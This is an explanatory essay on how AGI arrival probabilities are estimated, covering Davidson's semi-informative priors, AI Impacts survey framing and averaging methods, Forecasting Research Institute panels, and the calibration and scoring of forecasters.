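This low figure comes much more from the initial 1 in 300 than from the 64 failures. Someone who started at 1 in 300 already expected a long wait, so 64 years without success only lowered the yearly chance to 1 in 364. Someone who started at Laplace's 1 in 2 would have dropped to 1 in 66. Davidson concluded that decades of failure rule out very confident forecasts of early arrival but cannot justify a probability much below 5 per cent by 2036. Anyone with a lower figure must have thought from the outset that AGI was extremely hard, or be relying on other evidence.

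How fast the yearly chance falls also depends on v, a measure of how sure the forecaster was of her first guess. Coefficient Giving's full report gives the chance after n failures as 1 / (N + n/v), where 1 in N is the starting chance. If she starts at 1 in 100, fifty failures lower the chance to 1 in 600 with v = 0.1, 1 in 150 with v = 1 and 1 in 105 with v = 10. As v grows, the yearly chance stays closer to its starting value, and the curve approaches an exponential. Davidson mostly used v = 1 because the updates from other values seemed to him too large or too small.

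### Where the 1 in 300 came from

The first-trial probability is the most important input. Davidson looked for historical comparisons, which he called reference classes, and admitted that all were weak evidence.

He put the most trust in the comparison with ambitious technologies that an established scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successful advances, with a median completion time of 75 years. After adjusting for the failures that such a list leaves out, he arrived at a cautious estimate of 1/300, equivalent to a 25 per cent chance within the first century. His optimistic estimate was 1/50.

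The history of technologies that transformed work and society suggested an upper limit of about 1/130, if only the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions count and such events are more likely when technology is advancing quickly. Well-known mathematical conjectures have a similar chance of being resolved in a given year, about 1/170, though proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. He also wanted to avoid a number so high that applying it to every ambitious goal of current science would imply a flood of breakthroughs. He favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5 to 9 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

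Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4 per cent. This seems to be a mistake, since 4 per cent is his result for the probability of AGI by 2036. A reader who put 4 per cent, or 1/25, into the rule would get 15 per cent by 2036.

### Counting researchers and computing power

A year in which twice as many people work on AI should perhaps count as more than one trial. Research fields typically grow by about 4.3 per cent a year, so Davidson counted each 4.3 per cent increase as one trial. He estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11 per cent a year, which makes roughly 2.6 trials a year. This gives about 166 failed trials up to 2020 and 42 more trials by 2036. The rule then gives 42 / (300 + 166 + 41), or 8 per cent, twice the figure for calendar years. The extra failures lower the probability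 only slightly because N is so large.

Davidson estimated that a 5 per cent increase in computing power helps as much as a 1 per cent increase in researchers, so he counted roughly every 20 per cent increase in the largest computation used to develop an AI system as one trial. The largest in 2020 was for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million. He assumed that by 2036 computing power would be 100 times cheaper and the most expensive system would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. These assumptions give roughly 40 to 80 trials from 2020 to 2036, after about 220 between 1956 and 2020, and a 7 to 13 per cent probability of arrival by 2036.

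Davidson's central estimate for computing power was higher still, at 15 per cent, because he also used estimates based on the human brain. One of them assumes that AGI was impossible until developers could afford enough computation to run a brain for two weeks. Developers passed that point only recently, so the decades of failure before it are not evidence about the chance of success since.

To combine these approaches, Davidson gave a weight of 30 per cent each to trials counted in years, researchers and computing power, and 10 per cent to AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any approach that had assigned a high probability to AGI arriving before 2021. This gave an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. His low estimate of 1 per cent came from a first-trial probability of 1/1000, no weight on computing power and a 20 per cent chance that AGI is impossible. His high estimate of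 18 per cent came from a first-trial probability of 1/100, rapid growth and mostly late starting dates.

The curve has a very long tail. Epoch AI reads it as giving about a 6 per cent chance of arrival before 2030, 10 per cent by around 2044 and 20 per cent before 2100, with the median after 2100.

### What the rule leaves out

The person in isolation knows nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson listed this as a major weakness and said it made his near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. He offered the result as a starting point to adjust in light of such evidence, not as his final opinion.

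The rule also makes 1957 the most likely single year for AGI, because the yearly chance only falls after that. Davidson tried more realistic models in which AGI needs several separate achievements. In these models, the yearly chance starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. To compare the models, he kept the probability of AGI within the first 100 years the same in each. According to the full report from Coefficient Giving, the chance of AGI by 2036 then rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and 6.9 per cent with a hundred, because requiring more achievements moved probability from the first decades of research to later ones.

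That result depends on not knowing how many achievements are still missing. Under Laplace's rule, a single missing achievement has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. If three are missing and they are independent, the chance that all of them arrive by then is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. Someone who follows AI research closely might have a view on whether the number is one or three, which would change the forecast far more than the choice between Davidson's kinds of trial.

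### The forecast since 2021

Coefficient Giving also reports that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowers the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent. AGI in Davidson's sense had not arrived by the end of 2025, so his method now gives 4.6 per cent if one changes nothing else.

Most of the fall comes from having fewer years left. With trials counted in years, there had been 69 failures by the start of 2026, and 11 years remained. The rule gives 11/379, or 2.9 per cent, down from 4.2 per cent when 16 years remained. The chance for the next single year has barely moved, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369, so a ministry that always looks five years ahead would have had almost no reason to change its plans.

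Forecasters who looked at AI itself moved in the opposite direction. Ord's chart in *Broad timelines* shows the average Metaculus forecast falling from about 50 years to about five within five years. He also cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who recalls that "short timelines" used to mean 10 to 20 years. Ord puts the chance for the next five years at about 1 in 5, while Davidson's rule with calendar years gives 5/373, or 1.3 per cent. The two estimates are for different milestones, but most of the gap presumably comes from the evidence that the person in isolation never hears.

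Some of Davidson's inputs are also out of date. According to *Timeline*, AI investment is on course to exceed a trillion dollars a year, so his figure of $100 million for the most expensive system of 2036 looks far too low. Replacing it with his highest figure, $100 billion, would nearly double the estimate based on computing power, from 11 to 20 per cent, before allowing for the years since 2020.

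It has also become harder to say whether another year has passed without AGI. In February 2026, a piece in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems should already count as AGI. Ord uses a slightly stricter standard but calls the question debatable. The same year can therefore count as a failed trial for one person and a success for another.

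## How survey questions and averaging change the early probabilities

AI researchers know what current AI systems can and cannot do, which is evidence that Davidson's person in isolation lacks. The largest survey of them is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

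The 2023 AI Impacts curve gave a 10 per cent chance that by 2027 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. To produce it, AI Impacts asked each researcher for three numbers, fitted a curve to each set of three, and averaged the curves. The result looks like one person's forecast, so a ministry could easily mistake 2027 for the researchers' own 10 per cent date. Tom Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) repeats the analysis with different choices at each step, and some of those choices change the early probabilities a great deal.

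### Asking for a date or for a probability

Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached within certain periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts received 1,714 responses about machines doing every task, and also asked about machines doing every occupation. The table shows the median answers before any curve-fitting, as Adamczewski lists them.

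| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10 per cent chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50 per cent chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90 per cent chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

For tasks, the median answer put a 10 per cent chance at 5 years when researchers named a date, but at 10 years when they named a probability. The 50 per cent point also doubled, from 20 years to 40. If researchers had a settled curve in mind, both forms of the question would produce points on that curve.

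The near-term probabilities differ more. A lognormal fitted to the median dates for a 10 and a 50 per cent chance gives a 10 per cent chance within five years and 1.7 per cent within two. One fitted to the median probabilities for 10 and 20 years gives 2 per cent within five years and 0.1 per cent within two. A ministry planning two years ahead would therefore get a probability more than ten times as high from the half of respondents asked for dates as from the half asked for probabilities.

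The same thing happens with narrower milestones. When asked for the probability that AI could do the job of a retail salesperson by 2043, respondents gave a median answer of 50 per cent. When asked for the year by which that probability would reach 50 per cent, about 85 per cent of respondents named 2043 or earlier. Adamczewski notes that asking for probabilities has systematically produced later forecasts in this survey than asking for dates.

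One possible explanation is that a person who has to name a 10 per cent date looks for one that feels early, and may choose a small round number of years without checking whether she believes the chance by then is 10 per cent. Someone who has to give a probability for the next ten years can answer zero, and at least 15 per cent of respondents did so for tasks. The second form is closer to the ministry's question, since the ministry knows its planning period and wants a probability, but that doesn't make the answers more accurate. The periods in the question may also influence people, who might think the shortest of three should get a small but not negligible probability.

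The shortest period the survey asked about was ten years, so a probability for the next two or three years has to come from the shape of a fitted curve, except for respondents whose own 10 per cent date was that close.

Estimates of small probabilities can be extremely sensitive to the format in which people give them. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 per cent when respondents answered as a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000, when they answered as "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as being struck by lightning. A researcher at the institute replied that this was a problem of measuring low probabilities rather than of how questions are framed in general. But near-term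 probabilities of AGI are often low too, so the problem is relevant to them.

### Tasks and occupations

Changing "task" to "occupation" has an even bigger effect. The published 2023 curves for full automation reach 10 per cent in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, and 50 per cent in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. But an occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so by the time machines can do every task, or soon after, they should also be able to do every occupation.

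The two sets of questions differed in other ways. Before the question about tasks, respondents read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations had no such instruction, and it came after questions about particular jobs. Someone who has just thought about how a machine would replace a surgeon may find it harder to believe that machines will soon replace everyone. A respondent who fears a war or a long depression should give later dates unless she is told to ignore them. But these differences seem unlikely to explain most of the 69-year gap.

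A reader who sees only one of these results can badly misjudge what researchers expect. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both the tasks and occupations dates. He therefore recommends a single headline curve that gives equal weight to both results.

The combined curve averages answers that probably cannot both be right. If the answers about tasks reflect what researchers really think, adding the answers about occupations makes the forecast worse. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might say experts have no stable opinion on the matter, but he thinks people will inevitably quote one number, so it should at least reflect both questions. For a near-term decision, it is probably safer to keep the two apart. A ministry that sees medians of 10 per cent for tasks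 and 0 per cent for occupations can tell that the ten-year probability is unstable, which a single figure in between would hide.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. A gamma curve, like a lognormal, can match two of the answers but usually misses the third. Respondents typed their answers into text boxes and never saw the fitted curves.

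Fitting a gamma curve works well for typical answers. A curve through the median 10 and 50 per cent dates for tasks, at 5 and 20 years, reaches 90 per cent after a little over 52 years, close to the median answer of 50. The fit is poor for people who expect AI either very soon or much later. Suppose a respondent gives a 10 per cent chance within 2 years, 50 per cent within 30 and 90 per cent within 60. The gamma curve that AI Impacts' method would choose passes almost exactly through the last two points but gives about 0.1 per cent within 2 years, a hundredth of the respondent's answer.

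It does this because the method minimises the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. By that measure, turning 10 per cent into 1 per cent is no worse than turning 50 per cent into 41, since both are off by nine percentage points. But the first error makes a one-in-ten event into a one-in-a-hundred event. Adamczewski recommends a different measure, the log loss:

L = −Σ [p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

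Here p is a probability the respondent stated, q is the fitted probability at the same date, and the sum covers her three answers. L is smallest when every q equals its p. Fitting 1 per cent to a stated 10 per cent raises L about nine times as much as fitting 41 per cent to a stated 50 per cent.

In the actual survey, when a gamma curve fitted badly, the worst error was always at the 10 or 90 per cent point, never the 50. One respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent. For another, the odds at the 10 per cent point were wrong by a factor of 13, which turns 10 per cent into either 0.8 or 59 per cent, depending on the direction of the error. About one respondent in six had a fit at least that poor.

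Adamczewski found that these errors, though they seem serious, hardly affect the early part of the published curve. He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three answers, and the average over all respondents barely changed. Switching to the log loss or to other standard families, such as the Weibull, also made little difference. The effect may be small because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he does not fully understand the reason.

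The choice of curve therefore matters much less for a large group than for one person. The comparison is weaker evidence of this for the first two or three years, when an error of one percentage point could double the probability but would be hard to see on a chart.

### Averaging probabilities or dates

An analyst with a curve for each respondent still has to combine them. Imagine two forecasters with normal distributions. Anna's has a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 2, and Ben's has a mean of 25 years and a standard deviation of 8. Their probabilities of arrival within three years are

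Anna: Φ((3 − 5) / 2) = Φ(−1) = 15.9%

Ben: Φ((3 − 25) / 8) = Φ(−2.75) = 0.3%

and the average of the two is 8.1 per cent.

One could instead average their dates, by taking the point halfway between Anna's date and Ben's at each probability level. For normal curves this produces another normal curve, with a mean of (5 + 25) / 2 = 15 years and a standard deviation of (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 years. The probability of arrival within three years is then Φ((3 − 15) / 5) = Φ(−2.4), or 0.8 per cent, compared with 8 per cent from averaging their probabilities.

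Some statisticians favour a third method, the geometric mean of odds. Anna's odds of arrival within three years are 0.159 / 0.841 = 0.189 and Ben's are 0.003. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives odds of 0.024, or a probability of 2.3 per cent.

| Method | Chance within 3 years | 10 per cent date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 8.1% | 3.3 years | 9 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 5.6 years | 9 years |
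| Average the dates | 0.8% | 8.6 years | 15 years |

The right way to combine Anna's and Ben's forecasts depends on why they disagree. If Anna thinks that current methods are sufficient and Ben thinks that AGI needs a new idea, probably only one of them is right. A listener who cannot tell who is right should average their probabilities. Averaging their dates would make her 68 per cent sure that AGI will arrive between years 10 and 20, although Anna gives that decade less than 1 per cent and Ben gives it 24 per cent.

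Averaging dates makes more sense when two forecasters agree about how AGI will be built and have each roughly estimated how long the work will take. Their errors may then partly cancel, as when two surveyors measure the same field. AI researchers seem to disagree about which methods will work as well as how long they will take, so averaging their probabilities is probably the better choice. For a near-term decision, averaging probabilities also means that a serious warning from a minority still counts.

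The geometric mean of odds gives much more weight to very small probabilities than the ordinary average does. In Adamczewski's example, one person says 10 per cent and another says 1 per cent. The ordinary average is 5.5 per cent and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2 per cent. If the second person says 0.1 per cent instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05 per cent, but the geometric mean falls to 1.0 per cent. This greater sensitivity is an improvement if the second person has good reason to distinguish 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent, and a mistake if she is overconfident.

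### The mean and the median in the survey

Averaging dates and taking the geometric mean of odds both fail with the survey's answers. Dates have no upper limit, so a few enormous answers determine the average. For tasks, the mean answer was 1,310 years for the 50 per cent date and about 457,000 years for the 90 per cent date. The geometric mean of odds fails because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, and a single zero makes the combined probability zero.

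Adamczewski tried replacing the most extreme probabilities with milder ones, such as 1 per cent and 99 per cent, but the result depended heavily on where he set the limits. The geometric mean came close to the ordinary average only when he set them at around 10 and 90 per cent. He considers those limits drastic, because the survey includes questions about people's 10 and 90 per cent dates.

This leaves the mean of the probabilities, which AI Impacts uses, and their median. The two differ most in the near term, the period the ministry is interested in. For tasks, the mean probability within ten years was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent. For occupations, the mean was 6 per cent and the median zero within ten years, rising to 12.3 and 2 per cent within 20 years.

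The averages are higher because a minority gave high probabilities. At least 15 per cent of respondents gave at least a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task within ten years. Their answers alone contribute at least 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 percentage points to the average of 18.3 per cent. At later dates, most respondents are nearly sure that AI will have arrived, and a sceptical minority pulls the average down.

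The survey took place in autumn 2023, so the median answers to the two forms of the question, five years and ten years, correspond to 2028 and 2033. The published 10 per cent date of 2027 is earlier than both because it is when the average of everyone's probabilities reaches 10 per cent. The average can reach that level while most respondents still give much lower probabilities.

Adamczewski prefers the median, but he has very low confidence that it is better. He chose it because taking the median of the probabilities at each date gives the same curve as taking the median of the dates at each probability, so an analyst does not have to choose between the two. But the median could be dangerous in an emergency, because it can hide a risk that few governments would want to ignore. If 40 per cent of researchers were sure that AGI would arrive within two years and the other 60 per cent were sure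 that it wouldn't, the median probability would be zero, while the mean would be 40 per cent.

AI Impacts' earlier charts also surrounded the average curve with a narrow band, a 95 per cent confidence interval showing how much the average might have changed if a different sample of researchers had answered. The average is quite precise because so many researchers responded. Their individual forecasts differ widely, and a band covering 95 per cent of their curves would fill almost the entire chart. Someone who mistook the narrow band for the range of expert opinion would think that researchers nearly agreed.

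### Two points instead of a median

Adamczewski asks people who report the survey to give at least two points on the curve. He summarises it as a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103, using the median and combining the answers about tasks with those about occupations. AI Impacts' method puts the 20 per cent date for tasks alone at 2031, 17 years earlier.

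In a longer summary, he would add how much the experts disagree. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 a probability below 1 per cent, and another quarter gave it more than 60 per cent. This is more informative than the 20 per cent alone because it shows that the figure lies between groups with very different expectations.

Two points are clearly better than a median alone, and they fit in a sentence. But Adamczewski's earlier point is more than twenty years away, so it shows only that the probability for the next two years is between 0 and 20 per cent. The answers about the next ten years would be more useful to a ministry. They have a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent for tasks, and a median of zero and a mean of 6 per cent for occupations, and they require no curve-fitting. Adamczewski says that the raw answers may be preferable for someone interested in only one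 question in one form.

### The results published in 2026

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024, and its *FAQ* (2025) describes the methods as very similar across rounds. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the 50 per cent date for tasks moved from 2047 to 2042, and that the date for occupations is now 2098. The gap between the two has narrowed from 69 years to 56, and according to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey still do not know why it is so large.

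The article reports only the 50 per cent dates, so readers cannot tell what happened to the early probabilities. Suppose every waiting time on the 2023 curve for tasks shrank in the same proportion as the median, which fell by about a quarter, from roughly 24 years to 18. The 10 per cent date was three or four years away in 2023, and would now be two and a half to three years after December 2024, which is still around 2027. The median can therefore move five years earlier while the 10 per cent date hardly changes, because the new survey started more than a year later.

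The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. Respondents could not have known about anything that happened in AI in 2025 or 2026, and a "ten-year" probability from this survey covers the period to December 2034.

It is also unclear whose views the survey's early probabilities represent. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its sample. If these researchers expect AI sooner than others do, the survey's early probabilities are too low. Sarma and colleagues mention that people who are optimistic about a field's potential are more likely to work in it, which could bias the probabilities upward.

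### Forecasting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AGI in April and May 2026. The experts' median of 2050 assumed that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which they considered 80 per cent likely. For the overall probability to reach 50 per cent, the conditional probability must therefore reach

50% / 80% = 62.5%.

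This is halfway between the experts' conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them gives an overall median of about 2057. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, also gave 80 per cent, with a conditional median of 2047.

The condition that AGI arrives before 2100 matters less for the near term. Given that condition, a lognormal through the experts' 25 and 50 per cent dates implies a 3 to 5 per cent chance of AGI within five years, and multiplying by the 80 per cent chance that the condition holds lowers this by less than one percentage point. The wording of the milestone could matter more. A majority of the panel might not agree that AGI exists until some time after a company has built it, so the probability that AGI exists within five years should be somewhat higher than the probability that the panel will say so by then.

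An earlier question to the same panel shows how easily a forecast of opinions can be mistaken for a forecast of events. In 2025 the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and completes years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average they predicted that 23 per cent would choose the rapid one. The institute originally reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

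*A major flaw* points out that a predicted share of votes does not reveal the probability of winning. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote may be 90 per cent sure that the candidate will win.

Two invented panelists can give nearly the same answer for opposite reasons. One thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of unmistakably rapid progress, in which case 90 per cent of the panel will choose that scenario, and otherwise 5 per cent will. She expects an average share of

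0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%.

The other is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 22 per cent of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The first sees a 20 per cent chance of a majority for "rapid", and the second sees none. In general, an expected share of 23 per cent is consistent with any probability of a majority from zero to 46 per cent. A higher probability would raise the expected share above 23 per cent, because a majority requires at least half the votes.

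A member of the institute's team defended the question in the discussion, arguing that asking people to predict the panel's later verdict makes it possible to reward accurate answers even when progress has no objective measure. That is a reasonable purpose, and the 2026 question about AGI uses the same method but avoids the problem, because it asks for the probability of a definite event, a majority vote. In December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23 per cent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

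The post also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even "slow progress" included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and no option described less progress. The institute's researcher replied that "best match" covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. But people may take the middle option as the normal case and adjust their forecasts towards it. Only a second version of the question, with slower scenarios, could show how strong this effect was.

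### Two medians from a summit

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in work on catastrophic risks, asked attendees when AGI would arrive. They defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to publish the date by which they thought AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and the median was 2033. Forty-eight of them also gave a date for a 25 per cent chance, and the median was 2030.

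It is tempting to treat these as two points on one curve. Measured from mid-February 2026, the start of 2030 is 3.9 years away and the start of 2033 is 6.9. Fitting a lognormal as for Ord's dates, with 0.674 in place of 1.282 because the earlier date is a 25 per cent date, gives

s = ln(6.9 / 3.9) / 0.674 = 0.85.

The end of 2027 is 1.9 years away, which gives

z = ln(1.9 / 6.9) / 0.85 = −1.5

and a probability of about 6 per cent. If "by 2030" and "by 2033" mean the ends of those years, the two dates are 4.9 and 7.9 years away, and the probability falls to about 2 per cent. The survey did not specify which it meant, so a reader has to accept a threefold uncertainty before considering whether the attendees are right.

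But even an exact reading of the dates would not make this curve anyone's forecast. Suppose three people give the following dates, all referring to the start of the year:

| | 25 per cent date | 50 per cent date | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2028 | 2036 | 25% |
| Second person | 2030 | 2031 | 0.3% |
| Third person | 2032 | 2033 | Almost zero |
| Median of the three | 2030 | 2033 | 6% from the lognormal |

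The medians match those of the summit, but the median 25 per cent date comes from the second person and the median 50 per cent date from the third. Both put the chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2027 below 1 per cent. The average of the three people's probabilities is 8 per cent, almost all of it from the first person. The lognormal gives 6 per cent, which is neither the average nor the median of the three probabilities.

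The published spread of the summit answers allows a rough check without fitting a curve. A quarter of those who gave a 25 per cent date named 2028 or earlier, so each of them gave AGI at least a 25 per cent chance by 2028. Even if everyone else gave zero, the average probability across all 48 was at least 0.25 × 25, or about 6 per cent. If "by 2028" means by the start of that year, the average was probably higher than the 6 per cent from the lognormal.

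The group was also far from a random sample of experts. The organisers invited people who already worked on catastrophic risks, and someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe. One critic said online that the invitations favoured people who shared a particular cluster of views, and that publishing their answers as those of the field's leaders would amplify those views. The published results also leave out attendees who did not agree to publication.

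This effect is hard to measure, but a comparison with AI Impacts' respondents gives some idea of its size. Both surveys asked when machines could be built to do people's jobs better and more cheaply. The summit survey's median was 2033, and the AI Impacts survey's 50 per cent date for occupations was 2098. The summit survey asked about more than 90 per cent of jobs and AI Impacts asked about all of them, so some of the 65-year difference may come from the hardest tenth of jobs. Some may also come from the year or so between the surveys. The rest presumably comes from who answered and how their answers were combined into a single date. Separating these causes would require asking both groups the same question and combining their answers in the same way.

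## Whether forecasters' ranges have been wide enough

A ministry that asked both groups the same question would learn what each believes, but not whether to trust a stated 5 or 10 per cent chance of early arrival. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI can arrive only once, so nobody has a track record of forecasting it. However, forecasters have predicted many smaller events in AI, and some of those outcomes are now known.

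### How many cases it takes to test a 5 per cent claim

A forecaster is well calibrated when events she calls 5 per cent likely happen about 5 per cent of the time, those she calls 60 per cent likely happen about 60 per cent of the time, and so on. To test this, an analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability and compares the average probability in each group with the share of events that happened.

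*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) applies this test to an AI model that estimated its own chances of resolving open conjectures in mathematics. Its estimates for 87 problems averaged 62 per cent, and it solved nine of them, or 10 per cent. It solved two of the 42 problems for which its estimate was between 50 and 59 per cent.

Errors that large show up quickly, but checking small probabilities takes far more cases. Suppose a forecaster gives 5 per cent to each of 20 independent events whose true chance is 10 per cent. There is a 39 per cent chance that at most one happens, which would make her forecasts look accurate. With 150 events, about 7.5 should happen if she is right and 15 if the true chance is 10 per cent. An analyst needs about 150 events to have an 80 per cent chance of catching the error, if he accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly faulting an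 accurate forecaster.

Few people have made 150 such forecasts about AI. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had a clear outcome, and only some of those can have had probabilities near 5 per cent. The outcomes are also not independent, because one unusually strong model can settle a dozen questions at once.

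### Two ways to score a confident miss

Analysts also grade forecasts one at a time. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. This is the log loss that Adamczewski recommends for fitting curves, applied to a known outcome. Lower is better for both scores, and a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probability she believes.

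The two scores differ most when something unlikely happens. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 10 per cent and another gives it 1 per cent:

| | Stated 10% | Stated 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Logarithmic score if the event happens | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Logarithmic score if it does not | 0.11 | 0.01 |

If the event happens, the second forecaster's Brier score is only a fifth worse than the first's, but her logarithmic score is twice as bad. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1 per cent from a forecast of one in a million. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if a forecaster gives a probability of exactly zero to something that happens. The logarithmic score is probably the better guide for a ministry worried about early arrival.

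*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) names calibration and resolution as the two components of a good Brier score. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The AI model with the conjectures had some resolution but was poorly calibrated. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. But across all pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, it gave the solved one the higher probability 71 per cent of the time. A human forecaster may likewise know which milestones are closer but put the wrong probabilities on all of them.

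### The 2022 tournament

The best-known test of early probabilities in AI comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes. Four of those 38 concern AI benchmarks, or standard tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

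| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad question is the most like an AGI forecast, because forecasters had to predict the year something would first happen. The 2.3 and 8.6 per cent they gave were therefore probabilities for the early tail, with logarithmic scores of 3.8 and 2.5.

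If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 2.3 per cent chance, about one in 43 will happen, and people are more likely to write about that one than about the other 42. But a listener learns much more when such an event happens than when it doesn't. Suppose the listener starts out thinking it equally likely that the true chance was 2.3 per cent or 15 per cent. If the event happens, the listener should be 87 per cent sure of the higher figure, because it made the event 6.5 times as likely. If the event doesn't happen, the listener's confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50 to 53 per cent.

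The four AI results are closer to one surprise than to four, since they all depended on language models improving faster than people expected. Forecasters in the tournament also overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. This pattern looks more like ranges that were too narrow on both sides than a general bias against new technology.

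Individual forecasters also did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

Forecasters in the same tournament estimated how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, who analysed the answers with the institute, gives medians of 1 per cent for superforecasters, 3 per cent for all experts and 9 per cent for domain experts, though the last figure comes from only five people. Forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, defining AGI by a demanding Turing test.

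The superforecasters did worse on the benchmarks, but this is a weak reason to raise their 1 per cent. The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the institute found no meaningful correlation between short-run accuracy and views about long-term risks.

### Forecasts that AI systems overtook within months

The institute's later panel also underestimated AI, and the error showed sooner. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast how well the best AI system would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

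A reader commented that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. On a test this small, 14 per cent is about two problems, and luck can easily change a score by ten percentage points. Even so, the result came about five years before the median forecast.

But a wrong median does not prove that a range was too narrow. Half of all outcomes should be above a good median, and some will be far above it. Only the forecasters' upper percentiles could show whether they had allowed for a result like this. Some of them had, since a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent by 2030.

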